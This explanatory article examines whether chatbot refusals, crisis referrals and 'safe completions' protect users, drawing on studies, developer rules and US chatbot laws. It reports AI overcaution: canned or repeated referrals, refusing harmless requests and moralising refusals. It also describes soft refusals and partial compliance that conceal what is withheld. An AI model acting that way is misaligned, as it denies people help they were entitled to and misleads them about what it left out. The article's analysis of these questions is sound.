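# Does refusing and redirecting protect people who ask chatbots about mental health, medicine, law and money?

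## What do refusal, redirection and safe completion mean?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to what a user types. Many people now ask them questions they might once have taken to a therapist, doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. Companies often train their chatbots to handle such questions cautiously, usually for safety, by declining to answer all or part of the question and referring the user to a professional or a crisis line. A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service for people in acute distress, such as 988 in the United States. Whether this makes the user safer depends on what the chatbot could have written instead and on what the user does after reading the reply. Researchers know much more about the replies than about the users.

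### One question, five replies

Suppose a tenant in the United States is behind on her rent and finds a paper on her door giving her fourteen days to leave. She asks a chatbot whether she has to be out by then. Procedures vary from place to place, but *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (2024) describes the usual process: the landlord has to start with a written notice, a summons to court follows, and law enforcement can remove the tenant by force if the court then orders it. So normally no one can force her out on the fourteenth day.

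A refusal is any reply that declines to do what the user asked. A hard refusal declines openly and says little else, as in "I can't help with that." A politer version gives a reason, for instance that the chatbot is not a lawyer, but gives the user no more help. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, discourages this. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rulebook for how its models should behave, includes among its bad examples a reply to a stock-picking question that offers little beyond the statement that the model is not a licensed financial adviser.

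Or the chatbot might tell her that moving is stressful and offer a packing checklist. That is a soft refusal, a reply that steers away from the request without openly declining it. She may not notice at first that her question went unanswered. Soft refusals seem to be rarer than open ones, at least when the request is plainly harmful. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classed 90% of the refusals as explicit and 10% as implicit. Her question about an eviction notice isn't harmful, so those shares may not apply to it.

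"Please consult a qualified attorney in your area" is a referral. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, define the term broadly as any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, whether a clinician, a crisis line or a trusted friend. They also count advice to be near another person. The attorney line is a canned referral because nothing in it fits her situation. It doesn't address her deadline or the likelihood that someone who cannot pay rent cannot pay a lawyer. A fitted referral would point her to free legal aid for tenants and urge her to call this week. Canned referrals can be much worse. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on evaluating chatbots, reproduces a conversation in which a user has been crying in a car and is trying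 to write a sick-day message to a manager. In the sample replies, the chatbot says it is not qualified to help and lists two hotlines, then repeats this again and again in almost the same words.

A reply can contain a referral without being a refusal. In a full answer with a disclaimer, the chatbot tells her that she does not have to leave on day fourteen, explains why, advises her to stay and contest the case, and adds that it is not a lawyer and that she should check. *Objection Overruled!* (2024), which compared legal advice from lawyers and from a language model, contains a real reply close to this type. The reply was to a British tenant whose landlord was threatening eviction over a dog. The model discussed the tenancy agreement and the relevant statutes, and only at the end suggested legal advice or a housing charity such as Shelter.

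Safe completion is the newest of these terms. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, introduced it for a way of training models to be as helpful as the safety rules allow, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. In a safe completion, the chatbot might tell the tenant that it cannot judge whether her notice is valid, then explain what a notice does and does not do, tell her not to ignore any court papers, ask which state she lives in, and offer to find legal aid there.

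On her question the gap between the full answer and the safe completion is narrow. The full answer commits to a verdict on her own case and the safe completion holds that verdict back. OpenAI's rulebook, in its October 2025 version, draws the line in about the same place for law, medicine and money: give the user information, stop short of the definitive advice a licensed professional should give, and add a concise disclaimer. Its medical example is a user who gets dizzy on standing up. A list of common causes with advice on when to see a doctor passes, and a flat one-line diagnosis fails. (OpenAI revised the rulebook on August 18, 2026, but the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as how models relate to teenagers.)

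The gap widens when the rules require the model to withhold something substantial. The main example in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* is a request for the electrical details needed to set off fireworks from a distance. The model gives none of the figures. Instead, it refers the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offers to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

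### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers disagree about whether the fireworks reply, which opens with "Sorry—I can't help", is a refusal. Their disagreement affects how to read almost every number on the subject.

Yuan and colleagues use "safe completion" in two ways. In one stage of training, the model chooses between a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal with redirection, so safe completion and refusal are separate. But their scoring also credits a well-reasoned refusal that offers alternatives as a form of indirect help. Li and colleagues count any reply that doesn't do what the user asked as non-compliance, even if it supplies a safe substitute. Of the refusals they coded, 39% supplied one, and they describe those replies as safe completion in practice. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, an experiment on how people perceive refusals, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) treated everything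 short of full compliance as a type of refusal. That includes what they call partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out actionable detail without saying so. Partial compliance resembles a safe completion in content, but it lacks candour, as a soft refusal does.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the broadest definition in *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of people using chatbots for mental health support. They define refusal as any failure, open or not, to engage with a request in the way the user could expect in that context. They explicitly include "safety completion" replies that change the topic. Such replies would hardly count as safe completion in OpenAI's sense, since changing the topic need not help the user.

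Some automated measures of refusal check only a reply's opening words. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the chatbot could have answered safely. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measures it by comparing the start of each reply with a list of standard refusal phrases. A helpful reply to the tenant that began "I can't tell you whether this notice is valid" could easily count as an over-refusal on that test. Results also depend on which questions are used. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a model can look well calibrated on one set of harmless prompts and refuse far more often on another. One of the test prompts is a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process.

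*OR-Bench* (2024) calls refusal "a false binary", although it is itself a large benchmark for over-refusal. Whether a reply protects the user depends less on its opening words than on what it gives her. A reply that gives the tenant usable information about her own problem is a safe completion, even if it opens with a "no", while one that gives her a packing checklist instead is a soft refusal, even if its designers call it something else.

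### The harms on each side

The first reason developers refuse is to keep dangerous information from people who might use it to cause harm. Under the policy on illicit wrongdoing that Yuan and colleagues describe, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The person at risk may be a stranger, as when someone asks about explosives, or the user, as when someone in a suicidal crisis asks about means. The concern with the tenant's question is wrong advice rather than misuse. She could lose her apartment if a fluent reply misstates her state's deadline.

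Another worry is that chatbots take the place of human care. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered human connection essential to getting through a crisis. The researchers also collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. Many had done so because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening others. Referring these users back to human help directs them to something they had already been unable to reach or had decided to avoid.

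Refusal has its own drawbacks. The person gets no help, and some then give up. Abandonment here means that the user ends the conversation or the whole search for help after a refusal or referral. Refusal may also cause shame. Li and colleagues found that around 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category presented the request as morally wrong, although clinical guidance is to be non-judgmental. They measured the wording, not its effect on users, so the shame is an inference in their study. A refused user may also turn to a worse source, such as a forum where strangers give confident advice. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees moved to a different chatbot, which may or may not have been worse.

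Developers acknowledge these drawbacks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, rejects the idea that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe.

### What it means for a reply to protect someone

Answering and refusing can both cause harm, so "protect" has to be defined by comparison. A reply protects someone if it leaves them better off than the best available alternative reply would.

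This standard is deliberately demanding. The canned referral to an attorney is probably better than "I can't help with that", since a few tenants will act on it, but it still fails to protect the tenant if a safe completion would have left her better off. The "available" alternative is whatever the chatbot in question could actually have written, errors included, rather than an hour with a good housing lawyer. If its careful answers on eviction law are often wrong, the canned referral may be the best reply. Since a chatbot rarely knows who is asking, the comparison has to cover everyone who might plausibly send the same message, whether or not they have a lawyer in the family or anyone else to call.

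Much of the technical literature uses "safe" in a different sense. Yuan and colleagues, for example, grade a reply's safety by whether its text breaks the content policy. A hard refusal passes that test almost automatically, whatever happens to the person who reads it.

Ajmani and colleagues come closer to the sense needed here. They judge a chatbot's response to a crisis by whether it leaves the user more ready to take a positive step and less set on a harmful one. Readiness is easier to ask about than outcomes, but it is still a proxy for them. Their criterion also doesn't compare the response with alternatives, so a response could meet it by making someone slightly more ready to call a friend when another would have made them much more ready.

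### The chain a referral depends on

A referral helps only if several steps succeed. The chatbot has to recognise the situation. The user has to read the message, accept the suggestion, contact the person or service and get through. That person or service then has to give adequate help in time.

Recognizing risk is the step that researchers can test without any users, and results differ sharply by product. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of them. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) also tested companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. When the simulated user expressed suicidal thoughts, these apps gave a crisis referral in 5.4% of trials, compared with 82.9%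 for general chatbots. Indirect language is harder to recognize. *TherapyProbe* (2026) describes chatbots that catch an open statement of suicidal intent but miss a remark about whether anyone would notice if the speaker disappeared.

Models can also mistake an ordinary exchange for a crisis. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested models on exercises from prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory. It flagged 274 cases where a model inserted crisis lines or emergency services into an exercise that needed neither.

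The shares at successive links multiply, provided that each is a share of the people who made it through the link before. An invented example shows how fast this bites. Suppose 1,000 people in trouble write to a chatbot. It recognises the situation for 90% of them, 90% of those read the referral, 50% of the readers accept it, 50% of those who accept make contact, 80% of the callers get through, and 70% of those receive adequate help:

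0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.113

In this example, about 113 people out of 1,000 get the help they were referred for, although no single step loses more than half of them. Follow-through, the share of referred people who contact the recommended person or service, is 22.5%. Perfect recognition would raise the number who get help only to 126, while raising acceptance from 50% to 60% would bring it to 136.

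Care programmes run by professionals also lose people at each step. *The comparative effectiveness of Core versus Core+Enhanced implementation strategies* followed 8,988 young people in the juvenile justice system who needed treatment for substance use. Staff screened 87% of them and referred 25.1%; 19.6% started treatment, 7.6% became engaged in it and 4.0% continued in care. The largest loss came between screening and referral. Of those referred, 78.3% started treatment, perhaps partly because the justice system had power over them. In *A pilot study of a stepped-care brief intervention to help psychologically-distressed women*, carried out in Bogotá among women displaced by conflict, the programme referred every woman at risk of suicide, but only 26.1% reported completing the referral. A chatbot has less influence over its users than either programme had, so 26.1% is probably a better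 guide than 78.3% to how many would follow its referrals.

Everyone who drops out of the chain is left with whatever else the reply contained. After a canned referral, that is nothing. After a safe completion it is some information, good or bad. The comparison can be put in simple terms. Let *B* be the average benefit of adequate human help, *s* the share of people who reach it after a bare referral, and *s′* the share who reach it when the reply also contains substantive help. Let *A* be the average effect of that added content in itself. The bare referral is then worth *s* × *B*, the fuller reply is worth *s′* × *B* + *A*, and the fuller reply is better whenever

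*A* > (*s* − *s′*) × *B*

The case for refusing depends on either *A* being small or negative, because the content is dangerous or wrong, or *s′* being well below *s*, because a user who feels answered doesn't call for help. But *s′* could also be higher than *s*. For example, learning that a court date is coming gives a tenant a reason to call legal aid that "consult an attorney" does not.

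## Why do chatbots refuse and refer people to professionals?

Companies that run chatbots have to consider statutes, lawsuits and their own published rules for their models, as well as what would help the user. Several American states now require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Few of the new laws address medicine, law or money, so refusals on those subjects stem more from fear of blame and from developers' own policies.

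### What the statutes require

California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include notifying users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to a crisis service. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law defines a companion chatbot by its abilities, such as meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that this definition may include general-purpose assistants too.

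SB 243 requires a referral but not a refusal, so a chatbot could give the hotline number and go on talking. But one clause requires companies, from July 2027, to report each year on their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims takes this to mean protocols that keep the chatbot from engaging with a user's suicidal thoughts at all. A company that followed that reading would have its chatbot make a soft refusal, giving the number and then dropping the subject.

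A February 2026 draft of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) went further, requiring the chatbot to keep responding with the crisis line's details until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts. That comes close to mandating what happened to the user crying in a car, who got the same two hotlines again and again. The version passed in March drops the repetition and requires companies to draw on clinical best practices to decide what additional intervention the chatbot provides if the thoughts continue after the first referral. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define "additional intervention." It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as a Washington law that extends the duty to eating disorders.

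Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions or mental states. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. California, by contrast, requires companion apps to detect when a user is suicidal.

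The reach of the Illinois act is less clear. It counts reassurance in response to distress as therapeutic communication, but only in a clinical or professional setting, and it exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A general chatbot can probably still comfort someone in Illinois after a breakup, as long as nobody markets it as a therapist. A cautious company might still have the chatbot say it isn't a therapist and suggest seeing one. Tennessee's law is narrower. Since July 1, 2026, it has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

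New York considered a bill that would have covered the tenant's question. The original version of S7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if it came from a person. It covered medicine, psychology and law, among other professions. Users could have sued for damages, and a notice that they were talking to a machine would have been no defence. A full answer to the tenant might well have exposed the company to a lawsuit, even with a disclaimer, but a suggestion to consult a qualified attorney would not have.

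In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, argued that a chatbot posing as a doctor should meet the same standard as a human impostor. Her bill originally covered much more than impersonation. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that it would make it harder for chatbots to provide basic information, as Clark (2026) reported in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*. On May 26, 2026, the New York State Senate amended the bill to cover only operators who knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed practitioner. The amendment also removed users' right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general. Under that version, a chatbot could explain eviction notices as long as it didn't pose as a lawyer.

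Neither version became law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists the bill's return to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5 as the last action, and the legislature adjourned that week. The bill lapses with the two-year session at the end of 2026 unless the Senate takes it up again.

New York did enact a law on chatbots and minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From January 1, 2027, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars chatbots from implying a professional relationship with a minor or encouraging a minor not to seek professional help. It also bars them from using any health or well-being information a minor shared in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. On its face, that would stop a chatbot from asking a sixteen-year-old whether she called the crisis line it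 gave her the day before.

In November, Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI platforms warn users of possible inaccuracy. She cited free-speech concerns (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

Many more proposals are in progress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Congress has done much less. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework for children's safety (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

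None of the enacted laws described here requires a chatbot to turn away an adult who asks about an eviction notice, a dizzy spell or a pension. Rules on who may practise law or sell investment advice predate chatbots and could apply to them, but it is unclear how far.

### Why a bad answer can cost more than a missing one

American law generally holds people responsible for harm they cause more readily than for help they fail to give. A passer-by who ignores a stranger's chest pain usually isn't liable, but one who hands over the wrong pills may owe large damages. There are exceptions, such as when someone has already begun to help, and courts haven't settled how any of this applies to chatbots. If a chatbot gives the tenant the wrong deadline and she loses her apartment, she has a transcript showing the mistake. If it only tells her to consult a lawyer, she would have to show that the company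 owed her an answer and that the answer would have saved her home.

In an invented example, 10,000 tenants ask a chatbot about eviction notices. Compared with a canned referral, careful answers lead 300 of them to contest the case and keep homes they would otherwise have lost, but errors in the answers cause 20 others to lose homes they would have kept. The tenants as a group keep 280 more homes, but the company that runs the chatbot has 20 potential plaintiffs and gets no legal credit for the 300. If it had given everyone the canned referral, it would have had no plaintiffs, and the 300 would probably never have known that a better reply was possible.

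The tenants' interest depends on *A*, the average effect of the added content, counting both good and bad results. The company's legal exposure depends mostly on the bad results, so the company can have a reason to refuse even when *A* is large and positive. Better accuracy reduces this conflict because errors hurt fewer people, but some conflict remains as long as there are still errors and the company loses nothing by refusing.

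Suicide is different because, under statutes like SB 243, a missed referral can now cost a company $1,000 or more if the user suffers an injury. The law firm Baker Botts tells companies that Oregon's similar damages shift the economics of compliance from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". This brings the company's interest closer to the user's at the first step of the chain, recognising the risk. But an unneeded referral carries no comparable penalty, so companies have reason to refer users even when the signs of risk are weak. The company also gets the same legal protection whether or not the user follows the referral.

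Liability gives companies a reason to make chatbots cautious, but it is hard to know how much of their caution comes from it, and its effect on any particular reply has to be inferred. Companies also lose customers when their products are unhelpful. If liability were the only consideration, developers would probably tell their models to refuse far more than their published rules do. Many states introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that none had passed by the middle of the year. Companies can still be sued without new statutes. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under existing consumer protection laws, and families have sued over deaths.

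### What the developers' own rules ask for

Besides its Model Spec, OpenAI has usage policies that set out what customers may do with its products. The version it published on October 29, 2025 prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Reports soon spread that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical and legal questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied on X that the prohibition was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

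The earlier policies support Singhal's first point. They already barred businesses building on OpenAI's models from providing tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified person and a disclosure that AI was involved. The October text moved the restriction into a single list covering all of OpenAI's products and dropped financial advice from its examples. His second point is the company's own claim, not a measurement of replies, but it is consistent with that week's version of the Model Spec, which still let models give information on these subjects.

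The two documents still fit together awkwardly. Almost any useful reply to the tenant is tailored, since it depends on her state, the date on her notice and the reason for it. The Model Spec allows that detail, but the usage policies, read literally, might not. The company can also cite the policies in a dispute, whatever the model wrote.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic leans further towards tailored help. It wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation and comes from care rather than defensive caution. It considers over-caution as real a risk as harmfulness, and gives needless caveats as one sign of it. Anthropic warns that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Users can ask Claude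 to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk.

Claude has some duties that a business's instructions can't override. It should point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look elsewhere. Giving the packing checklist from the eviction example instead of saying "I can't advise on this" would break that rule.

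Anthropic's constitution doesn't draw OpenAI's line between information and definitive advice, and relies instead on Claude's judgment about harms and benefits. Claude could therefore give the tenant an assessment of her particular notice, with a level of confidence, while OpenAI's rules favour explaining how notices work and letting her draw the conclusion. Anthropic's usage policy is stricter with business customers, and requires a qualified professional to review legal, medical or financial advice before it reaches consumers. People may get a more cautious answer from a company's legal-help app built on Claude than from Claude itself.

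### A referral given or a person helped

A canned referral often fails the developers' own written standards. OpenAI lists one kind among its examples of bad responses, and Anthropic's constitution ties helpfulness to the person's real interests and long-term well-being. But these standards cover what the chatbot writes, and don't require either company to find out whether, for example, a tenant referred to legal aid called or whether anyone there answered.

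SB 243 requires each company to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. Oregon and Washington require companies to publish the same figure. The figure has some use because companion apps rarely made crisis referrals in tests, and a popular app that reported almost none for a whole year would attract attention.

The number of referrals a company issues is a poor measure of protection because it can rise for good reasons or bad ones. In an invented example, one company issues 100,000 referrals and 2% of the recipients contact the service, while another issues 20,000 better-matched referrals and 20% do. The first company would report five times as many referrals, but only 2,000 of its users would have made contact, compared with 4,000 of the second company's. Repeating the same hotline in every message would raise the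 first company's count further.

An earlier draft of SB 243, described in a California Legislature bill analysis, would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular independent audits. Comparing detections with referrals would at least have shown how often a recognised crisis led to a referral. The final law requires neither the detection count nor the audits. It also limits the annual report to the listed items, so a company that learned how many users had reached a crisis line could publish that number only elsewhere.

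## How do people experience being refused or referred?

Most people dislike being refused or referred. In experiments that compare different replies, participants rate bare refusals worst, and some people who use chatbots for mental health support describe refusals as causing shame or anger, or as feeling like losing a friend. But people also rate false answers above refusals, and participants told to imagine they have a malicious purpose still prefer that the chatbot help them. A bad rating therefore doesn't show that a refusal left anyone worse off.

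### What users and professionals told researchers

Tang and colleagues have studied refusals in mental health conversations most closely. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals, mostly therapists, psychologists or psychiatrists. Participants read scenarios in which a chatbot refused someone, and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the effect within the first hours and 4.07 for the effect over days, weeks or months.

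All four averages are within about half a point of neutral. If each person counts as one rating, the gap of 0.43 between users and professionals is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5, so chance could easily have produced it. The long-term figure is a prediction about someone in a scenario, since nobody tracked refused users for weeks. Only 13 of the 32 users had themselves been refused while seeking support.

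The scenarios also came mostly from complaints. Tang and colleagues searched news coverage and five Reddit forums on mental health, got 2,791 results, kept 18 and condensed them into seven scenarios. They acknowledge that people seldom write online about exchanges that went well. Relying on complaints probably lowered the ratings, so a more representative set of scenarios might have scored somewhat above neutral.

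The interviews are more informative. The researchers spoke with six users and ten professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each, and asked the professionals to comment on refusals that survey respondents had described. The researchers divide the experience into five phases, the first of which starts before any refusal.

One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbot characters, and everyone he knew described wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend, so when it declined to discuss something, he reacted with "how dare you?" A woman with a disability used a chatbot to save her limited energy for the people in her life. She said that without it she wouldn't socialise more and would just be more alone. The professionals worried that users expected more than chatbots could give. They wanted companies to explain the limits at the start, and one compared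 this to listing side effects on a medicine label.

Some users report being refused help they hadn't asked for. A man over 65 was chatting with a chatbot about how alcohol affects people as they age. He wrote that he could have a couple of drinks without feeling tired when he was young, but now a single drink made him very tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had only been making conversation, and he found the reply infantilising because he already knew he could call a doctor. He also began to wonder what would happen to what he had told the chatbot. Another user was asking ChatGPT about a prayer when it told her that it couldn't break curses for her.

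Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. A therapist made a similar point about a much harder case, a user who asks where to find methamphetamine. She understood why a chatbot would disengage, but in a clinic she would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug. For example, a landlord might have offered to overlook the rent in exchange for it.

The woman with the disability said her first hard refusal felt awful and left her ashamed, as if she had raised something improper. Yet she came to prefer hard refusals to soft ones. She said a soft refusal might feel gentler to a newcomer, but she had learned to spot the stock phrases in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, and after that she found it hard to tell what was going on. A hard refusal at least made it clear that something she had typed had triggered the refusal. One therapist worried more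 about people who already felt hopeless, who might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help, and he wished he had listened earlier, without getting angry. He considered himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The woman with the disability felt that a crisis line had invaded her privacy when it once checked her location, and she feared that an unnecessary call could bring the police to someone's door. Advice to take a walk outside ignored her disability and could add to her distress.

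After a chatbot turned him away, a younger man reasoned that it was only a machine trying to be safe, but he still felt that nobody could help him. Some users go elsewhere. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes several people who moved their AI companions off ChatGPT after guardrails and updates changed how the companions behaved. One professional interviewed described clients who feel betrayed when a professional intervenes after they disclose suicidal intent, and who decide to disclose nothing more. A human can often rebuild that trust over time, but the interviewee doubted that a chatbot could.

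Six interviews can't show how common these reactions are, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer. The interviews are better evidence of how a refusal can go wrong. In several accounts, the chatbot misread the user or gave a referral that didn't fit, and gentler phrasing alone wouldn't have fixed that.

### How much the wording matters

In *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on technical limitations and one on policy restrictions. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

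Zheng and colleagues measured the size of such differences by having 480 people in the United States each rate eight pre-generated replies. Participants were given a motive to imagine for each question. They might ask how to make fire without matches as a camper, or as someone who wants to be able to destroy evidence. The table shows the change in each rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

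| Type of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Feeling disturbed | Perceived transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | +1.58 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | +1.20 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | +2.27 | +1.10 | −1.77 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | +0.26 | −0.94 |

Of these measures, "feeling disturbed" is the closest to harm because it covers feeling personally bothered, hurt or distressed. Giving a reason or an alternative reduced the effect on this measure by roughly a quarter to a third, and partial compliance reduced it by more than four fifths.

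Participants rated partial compliance, a vague answer that doesn't disclose what it leaves out, as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason, presumably because they didn't notice what was missing. This does little harm to a camper, but a tenant who received a pleasant, vague paragraph about eviction could be satisfied and never learn that she needed to look elsewhere.

The advantage may also fade with use. The woman in Tang's interviews said newcomers find soft refusals gentler, but she had come to dislike them after long use. The experiment's participants were more like newcomers, since they saw each kind of refusal only once. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer some information to a bare "no". It is weaker evidence for concealing the "no", because the vague replies also stayed closer to the question. The open refusals that offered an alternative might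 only suggest general resources on a safer topic. An open refusal with as much relevant content as the vague replies might have done as well or better.

In Zheng and colleagues' main analysis, how well a reply matched what the participant expected was the strongest predictor of all seven ratings. This fits the professionals' wish for early disclosure. However, participants rated the match and their own reactions in the same questionnaire, which may exaggerate the link between them.

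How often a chatbot refuses also matters, according to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026). In February 2026 they showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions on subjects including health, law and finance, with prepared answers. Some answers were correct, some were false, and, depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals, with or without a reason. The reasons concerned knowledge, such as conflicting information, not safety.

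Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised the score to 1.91. When four were refusals, giving a reason raised it only to 1.41, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant. If refusals on safety grounds work the same way, a well-worded explanation will help an occasional user much more than someone who is refused every evening. Participants also did not consider the refusing system's other answers more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

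People also seem to dislike a refusal more when the reason given implies that they, rather than the chatbot, are at fault. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to their prompt and pick the better one. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, refusals that cited a technical limit or missing information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against an ordinary reply, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. The ethical refusals did less badly when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted to the request.

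Some of that gap may come from differences in what people asked. Chatbot Arena also shows a rival answer beside the refusal, which probably makes the refusal look worse than it would alone. But blame could plausibly explain part of the gap too. Li and colleagues point out that refusing because of inability places responsibility on the speaker, refusing because of policy places it on an outside authority, and refusing on ethical grounds places it on the person who asked. Most of the 16 models they tested relied on ethical reasons.

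The woman in Tang's interviews preferred a line from Replika, a companion app, which apologises and says it is still learning to talk about the topic. That wording avoids blaming the user, but if the company has ruled the topic out, it is untrue and may encourage her to try again. In that case, a chatbot could say "The rules I work under don't let me discuss this", which is accurate and also avoids blaming her.

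### Does feeling dismissed do harm?

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself cause harm, which it calls "abrupt refusal secondary harm". In its account, a person in severe distress confides in a chatbot, a scripted disclaimer cuts the exchange short, and the person is left isolated, which may raise the physical risk the refusal was meant to lower. Each step is plausible, and the interviews contain versions of the first two, but the claim about what follows is still a hypothesis. The experiments can't test it because they collected ratings within a single session, mostly from people judging prepared replies to questions they hadn't come up with themselves.

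People's ratings of a reply don't show whether it was good for them. Zheng's participants preferred the full answer even when they imagined a malicious motive. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it, and the motive for less than 0.1%. Nahar and colleagues' participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but still found them more satisfying than refusals. If satisfaction were the measure, a chatbot that invents a court deadline for the tenant would score higher than one that says it doesn't know.

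Feeling dismissed can still harm people by causing distress, which is serious for someone already close to a crisis, and it may also make them less likely to act on the referral. The man who later agreed with ChatGPT illustrates both effects. The advice was right, but he was angry at first, which delayed his accepting it. His is a single account, and finding out whether dismissed users make fewer calls would require data on follow-through.

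The earlier comparison valued a bare referral at *s* × *B*, the share who reach adequate help times its benefit. If the reply also hurts its readers by an average amount *D*, it is worth

*s* × *B* − *D*

and any effect of resentment on follow-through shows up as a lower *s*. For someone in a suicidal crisis, *B* can be so large that even a hurtful referral is worth giving. For the man who felt tired after one drink, *B* was probably close to zero, so the referral did little except annoy him. A chatbot that refers everyone who mentions alcohol imposes *D* on many people like him in order to reach the few who need a doctor.

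The mental health professionals Tang interviewed generally accepted that drawback. One argued that it is best to defer to human professionals, because nobody knows how a distressed user will interpret a chatbot's output and a clinician's first duty is to do no harm. The same interviewee conceded that a user might take the refusal as a sign that the AI was giving up on them, and a therapist said that a bare crisis number could feel as though the chatbot were hanging up. The professionals still thought a disliked referral could be the right one. The case of the man who changed his mind supports them, since his anger at the time was a poor guide to whether he needed help.

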